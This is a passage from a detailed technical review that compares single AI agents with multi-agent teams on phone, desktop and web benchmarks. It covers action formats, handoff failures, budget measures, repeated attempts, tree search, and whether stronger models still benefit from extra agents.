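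Zhao and colleagues found that the format in which a model gives its actions had even larger effects. In the first format they compared, the model calls a single tool and gives positions on a grid from 0 to 999. In the second, it calls separate functions for actions such as clicking and typing, and gives positions in pixels. With everything else the same, switching from the first format to the second lowered Qwen3.8 Flash Next's mean score from 81.64 to 28.90 but raised Kimi K3's from 32.72 to 87.66.

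Many of the failures were formatting errors, not mistakes in planning or reading the screen. In a task that required inserting an audio file into a presentation, Qwen wrote the horizontal position as [780] instead of 780, and the software rejected the answer. It made similar mistakes on both retries, so the run ended before it had clicked anything. Repeated format errors ended 20 of its 55 runs with the second format and 2 with the first. When the researchers later sent the model an error message after each rejected answer, it corrected 98.7% of these mistakes within the three allowed attempts.

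Differences in software are a serious problem for papers that compare a new team with a single agent's published score. The team usually runs on its developers' own software, with an action format and instructions that suit its model, while the single agent was scored on different software. That difference could produce a gap of 20 or 30 points even if dividing the work had no effect. A fair comparison would run the team and the single agent on the same software, and ideally on several kinds, because the best action format differs between models. Favreau and colleagues' merged agent nearly meets the first condition, since it kept most of the software used by Minitap's team of agents.

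The 52.74-point gap is an extreme case. Across 18 matched pairs of settings, the same switch lowered Qwen3.8 Flash Next's score by an average of 34.48 points and raised Kimi K3's by an average of 38.52. GPT-6 Astra's scores were much steadier, with means between 84 and 94 in the middle 80% of configurations.

### Types of handoff failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used classification of team failures. Six experts developed the categories from what they found in 150 records of teams at work. Experts who independently labelled the same records agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. A language model then labelled 1,642 records from seven systems that worked on coding, mathematics and general tasks.

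The failures fall into 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work. The most common types were repeating steps (15.7% of the failures found), acting inconsistently with stated reasoning (13.2%), failing to detect when to stop (12.4%) and disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%).

Five of the less common types describe ways to lose information between agents. The delivery fee could go missing through any of them:

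| What happens to the fee | Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent reads it but leaves it out of the note | Information withholding | 0.85% |
| The note includes it, but the next agent disregards it | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| The agents start their discussion again and lose it | Conversation reset | 2.2% |
| It drops out of the stored history | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% |
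| The next agent has no delivery cost for the first shop and assumes there is none | Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% |

Together these make up about 15% of the failures. The true share could be higher, because a missing fact can cause failures that are recorded under other labels. For example, an agent that doesn't know it has already searched a shop may repeat the search. The records also come from older models, and the systems mostly didn't operate apps or websites through a screen.

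In one recorded case, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor. It tried the email address anyway, and the login failed. The phone agent needed to report the problem to the supervisor. A longer instruction wouldn't have helped, because the phone agent already had the missing fact.

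Agents also tend to accept what other agents tell them without checking it. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate files and tools worked for different people or organisations. They found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against its source. An error in a note can therefore spread, which is one way a team can amplify errors, as Kim and colleagues found. The agents in the 2026 study couldn't open each other's files. An agent in an ordinary phone team could recheck the shop's page, but only if something gave it a reason to.

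### Writing notes from the full record

A team can avoid some of these losses by keeping the original record and writing each note from it. Many teams, including Mobile-Agent-v2, instead update the previous note. If a detail is lost from both the note and the memory, the planner can't restore it.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much is lost when agents pass on summaries, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. A single agent played each game eight times and kept its whole history. In a chain of eight agents, each agent played once and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. A person could state all the rules of a game within that limit, and an agent given such a statement almost always won. Even so, all six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. The notes did not pass on between 19% and 48% of what a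 model gained from its history.

Two variations show where the loss comes from. In the first, each new agent received the complete record, and the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not by itself lower performance. In the second, the next agent still received only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the record of every earlier game. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the two stronger of the three models tested. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained 47% of the rules instead of 24%.

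Liu asked the writer for evidence, for corrections to the inherited note, and for a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open questions, but these instructions helped very little. The rules took several games to work out, so the writer often didn't understand them yet when it wrote the note. An agent only has to copy a delivery fee, but it may still leave the fee out if it doesn't yet know that it will matter. Storing the whole product page would let a later agent find the fee once there is a second offer to compare.

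### Shared records and self-contained instructions

A structured record seems to help on real desktop software. *LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026) describes a system that carries three things from step to step: the current subgoal, evidence of what each step achieved, and feedback about errors or lack of progress. One model plans the steps, summarises their results and checks the finished work, with different instructions for each role. Ordinary code decides whether to continue, change subgoal or try to recover. The table shows results on OSWorld with Qwen3.5-9B as the model.

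| Version | Success | Tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47.6% | 252,000 | 26.1 |
| Without the persistent subgoal | 38.0% | 277,000 | 29.6 |
| Without summaries of each step's result | 43.0% | 276,000 | 31.9 |

Removing the persistent subgoal lowered the success rate by 9.6 points, or about 35 of the 369 tasks, which is probably too many to be chance. The loss from removing the step summaries is less certain, especially since the researchers ran each reduced version only once. Both parts saved at least as many tokens as they used because the agent took fewer steps.

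These results may be consistent with Liu's finding that a ledger helped little. LocalLSTC adds evidence from the outcome of every step, while Liu's agents had to infer hidden rules and rewrite the whole note after each game. A single agent could also keep such a record, so the results support keeping good records rather than using teams.

Another remedy is to write self-contained instructions, as ParaGUI's planner does, but a general reminder to do so doesn't always work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build AI agents. The main agent had guidelines to include relevant context when it delegated the coding, but it still left out required details about inputs and outputs in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). On compliance-review tasks, builds with these omissions scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. Harder tasks might cause both more omissions and lower scores, so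 the omissions may not explain the whole gap.

A safer method is to give the coding agent the original requirements file, so that it doesn't have to rely on the main agent's summary. A phone team can similarly show every agent the user's exact request, as Mobile-Agent-v2 does. This matters most for restrictions. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes how a summary can turn an order to stop into a caution, or a named person's required approval into an optional check. "Don't pay until Maria agrees" could become "Maria may want to confirm", and the agent at the checkout might then pay without asking her. Code that blocks the payment button until Maria's approval is recorded would prevent this even if every note left out the restriction.

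## One agent and a team on the same budget

A budget can be measured in several ways, and a team that does better than a single agent under one measure may do worse under another. A fair test should also let the single agent use the team's budget in other ways, such as attempting the whole task several times.

### What researchers can hold equal

Studies of apps and websites use five main measures of budget. Each one leaves something out.

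- Steps are easy to count, but a step limit usually ignores planners and checkers, because they don't touch the screen.
- Model calls include planners and checkers, but a call with one screenshot counts the same as a call with eight.
- Tokens reflect the length of each call, but a small model's tokens count the same as a large model's.
- Money accounts for the difference between models, but providers change their prices.
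- Elapsed time matters to a waiting user, but it hides how many workers are running at once.

Suppose a user wants the price of a blue kettle in two shops. A single agent running on a large model visits one shop after the other. A team has a planner running on the same large model and two workers running on a small one, each with its own browser. The figures below are invented, with every call taking 10 seconds and tokens costing $2 per million for the large model and $0.50 per million for the small one.

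| Measure | Single agent | Team | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on the websites | 24 | 28 | Single agent |
| Model calls | 24 | 32 | Single agent |
| Tokens | 120,000 | 124,000 | Single agent |
| Cost | $0.24 | $0.08 | Team |
| Elapsed time | 240 s | 180 s | Team |

The team would fail with a limit of 24 steps in total, but it could do the whole task three times on a budget of $0.24.

The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on OSWorld in which planning and reflection took up most of the agents' time. It adds that the field has no shared way to account for checkers' calls or the coordination of a team. The resources each step uses also depend on the history the agent carries, so *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats the step limit and the history as separate settings, with limits of 15, 50 or 100 steps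 and histories of 0, 1, 4 or 8 screenshots.

A single agent and a team can also use different amounts of the same budget. When Tran and Kiela gave both the same limit on thinking tokens, the teams usually used more of it.

### A comparison of 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, ran a much broader comparison, which they published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. Each of their 260 configurations combines a model, a benchmark and one of five designs. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks, and eight on the other two. One design is a single agent, and the others are teams:

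- In the independent team, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In the centralised team, an orchestrator gives work to three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
- In the decentralised team, three agents discuss the task for three rounds and reach a joint answer.
- The hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also exchange messages with one another.

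All five designs had the same tools and task prompts. Kim and colleagues also report matching the maximum number of iterations and the total number of reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per attempt.

At first sight, this conflicts with the teams' reported overheads of 58% to 515%. The overhead percentages match the average number of turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. The single agent took 7.2 turns and the hybrid team 44.3, so the hybrid team's overhead was

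(44.3 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 515%

The independent team took 11.4 turns (58% more than the single agent), the decentralised team 26.1 (263% more) and the centralised team 27.7 (285% more). On the same token budget, a team that takes more turns has fewer tokens for each one. With 4,800 tokens, the single agent would have about 670 per turn and the hybrid team about 110. Kim and colleagues argue that this leaves teams too few tokens to reason through tasks that need long chains of steps.

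Other figures in the study suggest that the budgets were not fully matched. The single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average and the centralised team on 46.3%. If both had used the same number of tokens, their successes per 1,000 tokens would also be almost equal, but the study reports 67.7 for the single agent and 21.5 for the team. The stated limits also differ, with 10 iterations for the single agent and 45 for the centralised team, whose three agents could each take three iterations in each of five rounds.

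The budget match therefore probably covers only some of the tokens, and the teams probably used more computation overall. This makes the results more convincing where the teams did worse than where they did better.

### Where the teams gained and lost

The table gives average success rates across the models. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
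|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | about 55% (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9.2%) | about 21% (−35%) |
| WorkBench: office tasks with software tools | 62.9% | 66.4% (+5.6%) | about 56% (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (+1.7%) | 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2.1%) | 44.4% (−14.9%) |
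| PlanCraft: making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39.1%) | 17.0% (−70.0%) |

Relative figures can make gains look larger than they are. The 80.8% gain on financial analysis is 28 percentage points, and the 9.2% gain on web browsing is 3 points. Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average relative change was −0.3%.

The financial questions split easily, since one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. In PlanCraft, each action depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes one lookup, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent's job was necessary.

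The kettle task is a chain of steps like PlanCraft's, while comparing prices across several shops is closer to the financial questions. These are only analogies, because none of the six benchmarks requires an agent to operate an app or website through its screen. BrowseComp-Plus tests whether agents can find and combine facts from several sources, not whether they can click the right button, fill in a form or recover from opening the wrong page.

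### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results. It predicts that adding agents helps less when the single agent already does well. In the part of the model that captures this, the effect of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect falls to zero when P is 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17. This corresponds to a success rate of about 45%, above which the model predicts that extra agents do harm.

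The true threshold could be well above or below 45%, because the 95% interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second number is also less certain than its p-value of 0.004 suggests, because results from the same benchmark are not independent. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.105, which is no longer statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the threshold effect their most robust finding, citing a corrected p-value of 0.004. That value is for a different part of the model, which shows that configurations score higher on tasks where single agents score higher, not that teams lose their advantage on those tasks.

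They also checked the threshold on 16 combinations of model and benchmark from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and found that it held for 94% of them. The published scores give the same figure, 15 out of 16, if the best of the four teams is compared with the single agent each time. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, so the best of four will often beat a low-scoring single agent by luck, which biases the check towards confirming the threshold.

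The single agent's average score on Terminal-Bench was below the threshold, yet most of the teams did worse. One team did slightly better than the single agent on WorkBench, even though the single agent's average there was well above the threshold. Whether the task can be split seems to matter at least as much as how well a single agent does.

### Two measures of amplified errors

The study reports two kinds of error amplification, which are easy to confuse. The task-level measure is

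error rate of the team / error rate of the single agent

A ratio above 1 means the team fails more tasks than the single agent. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing each team's overall average error rate by the single agent's gives slightly lower values, from 0.98 for the decentralised team to 1.18 for the independent one.

The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work comes from coordination failures. It is 4.4 for the centralised team, 5.1 for the hybrid, 7.8 for the decentralised and 17.2 for the independent. The last figure doesn't mean that the independent team failed 17 times as many tasks as the single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent failed 53% of them.

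The order of the trace-level values suggests that agents contain mistakes better when they check one another's work. But in the statistical model, the trace-level measure had no clear effect on success by itself once the other factors were included.

The full model explains only about 37% of the variation in results that it was not fitted to, or 41% with a different measure of each language model's capability. A much simpler version that uses only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little.

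The full model identified the best design for 87% of the configurations held back from the fitting, but these came from the same benchmarks as the configurations used to fit it. For each of three newer language models, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but another team did better. The full model is a useful summary of these experiments but a weak basis for choosing a design for a phone agent.

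### A desktop agent with and without its manager

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison for agents that work through a screen in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. They removed the manager from Agent S2, the desktop system in which a manager sets subgoals and a worker carries them out. The flat agent chooses each action itself and can change its plan at any step. Both versions used GPT-5 on 361 OSWorld tasks, with a limit of 100 steps per task.

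| Version | Success | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2, with a manager | 48.8% | 73.6 | 2,367 s |
| Agent S2, without a manager | 57.9% | 41.4 | 1,133 s |
| Agent S3 | 62.6% | 35.1 | 891 s |

Without the manager, the system completed about 33 more tasks with 44% fewer calls and in less than half the time. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 2 to 16 percentage points. The version with a manager did worse on every measure of budget, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the comparison. The researchers suggest that a modern model can keep a short plan in its own context, and that a manager's subgoals can go out of date as the screen changes.

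Agent S3 is the flat version with an added coding agent. The main agent can call it to write and run scripts, then receives a summary and a list of things to verify on the screen. Agent S3 is therefore a team of two by a strict definition. The further gain of 4.7 points could be chance, or it may come from the ability to run code.

This result is the opposite of Minitap's, whose phone team did much worse when a single agent took over all its roles. The two systems differ in many ways, including their models and instructions. In both studies, the researchers were developing the design that won, so they may have tuned it more.

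### Repeating the task with one agent

A single agent can use a larger budget to attempt the whole task several times and keep the best attempt. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Minitap's merged agent succeeded in 53.3% of its AndroidWorld runs. With two attempts per task and a perfect way of choosing between them, it would succeed in about 78% (1 − 0.467²), close to the team's 79.4%. Two attempts would take about twice as long as one, though, and the team needed only about 30% more device time than the merged agent, so the budgets don't quite match.

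In practice, two attempts would give less than 78%, because an agent tends to fail the same tasks again. Suppose the agent always solves 36 of 90 tasks, never solves 30, and solves each of the other 24 half the time. Its average success rate is still 53.3%. But a second attempt can help only with the 24 uncertain tasks, so at least one of two attempts succeeds on 36 + 0.75 × 24 = 54 tasks, or 60%.

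In general, if p varies from task to task with mean m, the share of tasks solved at least once in two attempts is

1 − (1 − m)² − variance of p

A second attempt adds less when the tasks differ more in difficulty. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, a second attempt would add nothing.

A real chooser also makes mistakes. It can't go wrong when every attempt succeeds, and it can't help when every attempt fails. If a is its accuracy on the remaining tasks, then

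success = share of tasks where all attempts succeed + a × share where only some succeed

If two independent attempts each had a 53.3% chance of success and the chooser were right 80% of the time, the overall success rate would be about 68%. In the 90-task example, it would be about 57%, only four points above a single attempt.

Actions that can't be undone are also a problem here, as they are with parallel workers. If two attempts at the kettle task both finish, Maria receives two messages, and choosing the better attempt afterwards won't unsend the other message. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also note that their method needs every attempt to start from the same state, which copies of a virtual machine can't guarantee when the attempts share an online account.

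### How Agent S3 chooses among its attempts

Comparing ten long series of screenshots is difficult, so the system first turns each attempt into a short account of what happened:

1. For each step, a model receives the action and the screenshots before and after it. The first has a marker where the click will land, and the second comes with an enlarged view of that area.
2. The model writes down what changed. These facts, with the first and last screenshots, form the account of the attempt.
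3. A judge receives all the accounts together and picks one attempt.

The narrator and the judge are extra agents, but they don't carry out the tasks. The table shows success on OSWorld with GPT-5.

| Attempts | Success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.6% |
| 2 | 64.7% |
| 3 | 66.1% |
| 4 | 68.0% |
| 5 | 66.9% |
| 10 | 69.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra attempts. The drop at five is probably noise, since another test with four attempts gave 66.5%.

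The failures are far from independent. If each attempt had succeeded independently 62.6% of the time, at least one of four would have succeeded on 98% of tasks, but the measured share was 74.7%. The published figures imply that, with ten attempts per task, all ten succeeded on about 128 of the 361 tasks, only some on 159, and none on about 74. A perfect judge would therefore have reached about 79%, so the actual judge achieved less than half of the possible gain.

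On the 159 tasks where the choice mattered, the judge was right 78.4% of the time, compared with about 62% for choosing at random. The researchers examined the 35 choices that OSWorld's code had marked wrong and decided that 23 were acceptable. Counting those as correct raises the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. However, they don't report a similar review of the choices the code had accepted, some of which may have been wrong.

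Eight of the remaining 12 mistakes came from false accounts. In one, the narrator missed a minus sign and recorded a colour setting of −17 as 17. The other four came from handoffs between the main agent and the coding agent. In a task to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A", one attempt finished correctly with a script. In another, the main agent didn't recognise that the script had worked and tried to redo the job by clicking. The judge preferred the second attempt, whose account described more activity.

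Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues estimate that narrating and judging cost about a fifth as much as the attempts. Ten attempts with selection therefore cost about 12 times as much as one attempt, for a gain of 7.3 points. If the attempts run in parallel, the increase in time can be much smaller than the increase in cost.

Money may be better spent on a stronger model than on more attempts by a weaker one. Ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini, with GPT-5 as narrator and judge, reached 60.2%, compared with 62.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.

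A stronger judge can also raise the success rate considerably. Ten attempts by Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a small open model, succeeded 33.3% of the time on average. When the same model also served as narrator and judge, the chosen attempts succeeded 40.9% of the time. With GPT-5 in both roles, the rate was 51.5%, although the small model still made the attempts.

Mixing models made the attempts more varied but barely improved the final choice. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made two attempts each, at least one of the four succeeded on 78.0% of tasks, compared with 74.7% when GPT-5 made all four. The attempt the judge chose succeeded on 66.7% of tasks with the mixed models and 66.5% with GPT-5 alone.

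On phones, three attempts raised success on AndroidWorld from 68.1% to 71.6%. That is four of the 116 tasks and could be chance.

Neither this study nor Minitap's compares repeated attempts with a team at equal cost. In the closest test, Koh and colleagues' team of agents solved more tasks per action than one agent making repeated attempts, but the action count left out the manager's calls.

### Searching through alternative actions

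An agent can also explore alternatives within a task instead of starting again. In tree search, each page the agent reaches is a node and each action is a branch. A model proposes several actions and scores them. The system carries out the most promising one and keeps the others, so it can return to an earlier page and try one of them.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) built such a system on GPT-4o, adding its parts one at a time, and tested it on 155 tasks from WebArena-Lite. The last column counts all the actions the model proposed, including those the system didn't carry out.

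| Version | Success | Tasks solved | Actions proposed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal per step | 47.74% | 74 | 9.3 |
| One proposal per step, invalid actions filtered out | 53.55% | 83 | 8.7 |
| Several varied proposals per step | 54.84% | 85 | 25.3 |
| The same with naive tree search | 51.61% | 80 | 24.8 |
| Full WebOperator | 60.00% | 93 | 31.3 |

Naive search lowered success from 54.84% to 51.61%, a difference of five tasks. This could be chance, but the results show no sign that the ability to go back helped by itself. The full system solved ten more tasks than the version with one filtered proposal per step, which could also be chance, and it needed more than three times as many proposals. With that many proposals, the simpler agent could have attempted each task about three times, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

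A change that included filtering out actions that couldn't work, such as clicking a disabled button, led to nine more solved tasks with slightly fewer proposals. Ordinary code does most of this filtering, so it needs no extra agent.

Naive search has trouble with websites because going back is unreliable. A simple system returns to the first page and repeats its earlier actions, but the page may have changed since then. Worse, one of those actions may have submitted an order or deleted an item. Dihan and colleagues deal with this in several ways:

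- Before a click, code flags buttons that might change stored data, and the system postpones them. Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to change anything.
- After an action, code examines the browser's requests to the website. If they indicate a lasting change, the system discards every earlier page and starts a new tree from the current one.
- To go back, the system repeats the necessary actions in a separate tab and compares each page with a saved copy. If a page doesn't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab alone.

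These safeguards limit the damage from an irreversible action but don't undo it. The largest gain came from better rules for choosing what to try next, which raised success from 51.61% to 58.71%. The rules favour safe actions early and delay both risky actions and declaring the task finished.

On all 812 WebArena tasks, the full system's success rate rose from 24.4% with 5 steps to 42.7% with 10, 48.4% with 15 and 54.6% with 20. Many tasks can't be completed in five steps by any method, so this rise isn't all due to search. About 40% of the successful runs backtracked at least once.

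Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLAN-MCTS*, search over subgoals, such as "filter the results by price", instead of individual clicks. A planner proposes subgoals, an operator carries one out, and evaluators score the result. If the operator fails, a reflector rewrites the subgoal. The system therefore combines tree search with a team. From each page s, it chooses the subgoal p with the highest value of

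Q(s, p) + c × √(ln N(s) / N(s, p))

Q(s, p) is the average score the subgoal has earned so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the page, and N(s, p) is the number of times the system has tried that subgoal. The second term is larger for subgoals the system has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how much weight those subgoals get. The score for each try is 0 if the operator didn't complete the subgoal. Otherwise it is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of progress towards the user's goal.

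With GPT-4o, this system completed 39.2% of WebArena tasks, compared with 35.8% and 37.2% for two earlier search systems on the same model. The three systems used different search budgets and software, so the small lead is weak evidence for searching over subgoals. In the same comparison, Zhang and colleagues list 45.7% for AgentOccam, which runs on the older GPT-4 Turbo and does no tree search.

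## Whether stronger models still need extra agents

Many of the team experiments used base models that companies have since replaced, so their results don't settle whether an agent built on a newer model still needs help from extra agents.

Researchers disagree about whether stronger models will still need extra agents. Some expect training to gradually build planning and checking into a single model, after which extra agents would only make the system more expensive to run. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* that newer models handle long contexts, memory and tools well enough to remove many of the original reasons for using a team. Others expect dividing the work to remain useful because people give agents longer tasks. Favreau and colleagues warn that over many steps one wrong action can derail an end-to-end model, and they conclude that reliability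 depends on a system's design as well as its model.

Both views can be right, because a stronger model makes a team less useful on the same task, but a longer task can restore the benefit. In Anchan and Sen's ledger example, handing over to a fresh agent after five of ten steps lowered the sum of the failure terms by 0.0425, which would more than offset a handoff that ruins 2% of tasks. If a better model were half as sensitive to context length, the reduction would fall to about 0.021 and roughly offset the same handoff. If ten steps remained after the handoff instead of five, the reduction with the better model would return to 0.0425.

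### GUI-Owl alone and inside Mobile-Agent-v3

*Mobile-Agent-v3* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an end-to-end model, GUI-Owl, and a team of agents that runs on it. GUI-Owl has 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. Working alone, it reasons about the screen, chooses an action and writes a short conclusion about the step. The harness keeps the conclusions and usually the last one to three screenshots, and drops the longer reasoning. The model therefore writes its own progress notes, whereas Mobile-Agent-v2 used a separate planner for this.

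In the team, copies of the model fill four roles:

- The Manager splits the request into subgoals, with the help of retrieved background knowledge, and revises them as the work goes on.
- The Worker picks a subgoal and acts on the screen.
- The Reflector compares the intended result with the new screen, labels the step a success or a failure, and explains any failure to the Manager.
- The Notetaker saves facts that later steps will need, but runs only after a step that the Reflector has labelled a success.

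In the kettle task, the Notetaker would save the price once the product page was open. If the Reflector wrongly labelled that step a failure, the price would be missing from the notes.

The training of GUI-Owl shows how a single model can learn to do a team's work. Ye and colleagues collected what each agent in a team had written at each step and used a language model to merge these texts into one line of reasoning. They trained GUI-Owl on the merged reasoning and the team's actions. Adding this data improved an early version's score on AndroidWorld. But they also trained the model on the inputs and outputs of the separate roles, so it learned to work both alone and in this particular team.

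The team completed 73.3% of AndroidWorld tasks and 37.7% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 66.4% and 29.4% for GUI-Owl alone. But the team ran on the 32B model and the single agent on the 7B model, so the gap combines the effect of the team with the effect of a much larger model. A version of the 7B model with extra desktop training scored 34.9% alone on OSWorld-Verified, 2.8 points below the team.

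Ye and colleagues also tested several models in Mobile-Agent-E, an older team of agents. The table combines those results with the scores of models working alone on AndroidWorld.

| Model | Alone | In Mobile-Agent-E | In Mobile-Agent-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% | 59.5% | – |
| GUI-Owl-32B | – | 62.1% | 73.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 46.6% | 14.8% | – |

In the only comparison that tested the same size of GUI-Owl alone and in a team, the 7B model completed about eight fewer tasks inside Mobile-Agent-E than alone, though that difference could be chance. The team's design and the model's training also matter. The 32B model scored 11 points higher in Mobile-Agent-v3 than in Mobile-Agent-E, and the researchers had trained GUI-Owl for the roles in Mobile-Agent-v3.

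UI-TARS-72B, another model trained to operate screens, completed less than a third as many tasks in the team as it did alone. Ye and colleagues attribute such results to the models' difficulty following a planner's instructions. Training a model to work alone can therefore make it perform poorly in a team. In that case, a low team score is little evidence of whether a team could help a model that follows instructions well.

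### The same 7B model on harder phone tasks

*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison, with GUI-Owl-7B on both sides. The benchmark has 149 phone tasks in 27 apps, designed around how people use an assistant. Some requests are vague or contradict what is on the phone. In other tasks, a call comes in or the app crashes halfway through. The benchmark counts only the tokens the models write, not the screenshots and text they receive.

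| System | Tasks solved | Output tokens per step | Output tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B alone | 10 (6.7%) | 146.5 | 0.37 million |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 with GUI-Owl-7B | 18 (12.1%) | 438.7 | 1.64 million |
| MAI-UI-8B alone | 19 (12.8%) | 102.9 | 0.60 million |

The team solved eight more tasks than the single agent. It wrote three times as many tokens per step and took about 47% more steps, so it wrote 4.4 times as many tokens in total. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the team's gain runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 12, so its lead could be due to chance.

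The team solved three more tasks with interruptions and three more that require gathering information from many screens. Both are kinds of task where a checker and saved notes should help. It solved two fewer of the vaguely worded tasks. These counts are too small to tell which role caused the gains.

The single agent could have attempted every task about four times with the tokens the team used, but Gong and colleagues did not test this. MAI-UI-8B, a better-trained model of similar size from Alibaba, solved one more task alone than the team did, with just over a third of the team's output tokens.

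### Smaller gains with a newer model

If training makes extra agents unnecessary, a team's lead over a single agent should shrink when a stronger model fills every role. Gao and colleagues tested this on programming and mathematics tasks, not on operating apps or websites. They took the scores that the developers of three agent teams had published with an early ChatGPT model and ran the same tests with the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash.

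| Team and test | ChatGPT, single agent | ChatGPT, team | Gemini, single agent | Gemini, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, short programs (HumanEval) | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Self-collaboration, short programs (MBPP) | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Debate, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 77% | 85% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

With stronger models, the team also removed a smaller share of the single agent's errors. The share fell from 63% to 31% on the first test, from 33% to 6% on the second and from 35% to 13% on the third. The team's smaller gains are therefore only partly explained by the single agent already scoring over 90%, which leaves few points to add. This agrees with the small gain that Wu and colleagues' web planner gave Gemini 2.5 Pro.

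However, Gao and colleagues could not reproduce the self-collaboration team's original gain, so they rewrote its instructions and removed one of its three agents. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from an original result that was too high.

The team still had a clear lead on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, where Gemini's accuracy rose from 25.0% with a single agent to 38.3% with a team. The team used about 20 times as many tokens as the single agent. Across all the tests where the researchers counted tokens, teams used 1.2 to 220 times as many input tokens as single agents and 2 to 22 times as many output tokens.

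### Using the team only for hard tasks

Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid paying for a team on every task. With routing, a model rates the difficulty of each request, and only the hard ones go to the team. If a share p of requests goes to the team, the average cost per request is

cost of rating + p × cost of the team + (1 − p) × cost of the single agent

On a mixture of school and competition mathematics, routing was 2% more accurate than using the team for everything, at half the cost.

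With a cascade, the single agent always tries first, and the team takes over only if a check finds that the answer is wrong. If the single agent's answer passes the check in a share s of cases, the average cost, leaving out the check itself, is

cost of the single agent + (1 − s) × cost of the team

The cascade scored at least as high as either system alone on all seven tests, but much of the gain may come from having a second attempt and a good check. On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, the single agent scored 62.9%, the team 62.3% and the cascade 71.2%. Since the team did no better than the single agent there, a second try by the single agent might have worked just as well.

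A cascade also suits programming better than phones, where an agent can't always undo a failed attempt and model judges often misjudge finished tasks. Routing avoids the first problem because it chooses between the single agent and the team before either has acted. But it has to recognise hard phone tasks in advance, which may be difficult when the app's menus make the task hard and not the request itself.

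### When the strongest model gained most

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but found the opposite in some models. Starace preregistered the study, publishing the predictions and the analysis plan before collecting the data.

GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, which may need to search the web, read files or run code. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each, and tested five models in three harnesses:

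- ReAct is a single agent that alternates between reasoning and acting.
- Planner-Actor-Rater is a team in which one agent splits up the task, one carries out the parts with tools, and one reviews progress and can ask for changes.
- Planner-then-executor has one call write a plan without any tools, after which a fresh context receives the plan and does the work.

On the harder questions, the three-role team raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, from 56% to 84%. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 22 points and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6 points and GPT-5.5 gained 2, but both gains could be due to chance. On the easier questions, the only clear gain was 13 points for Sonnet.

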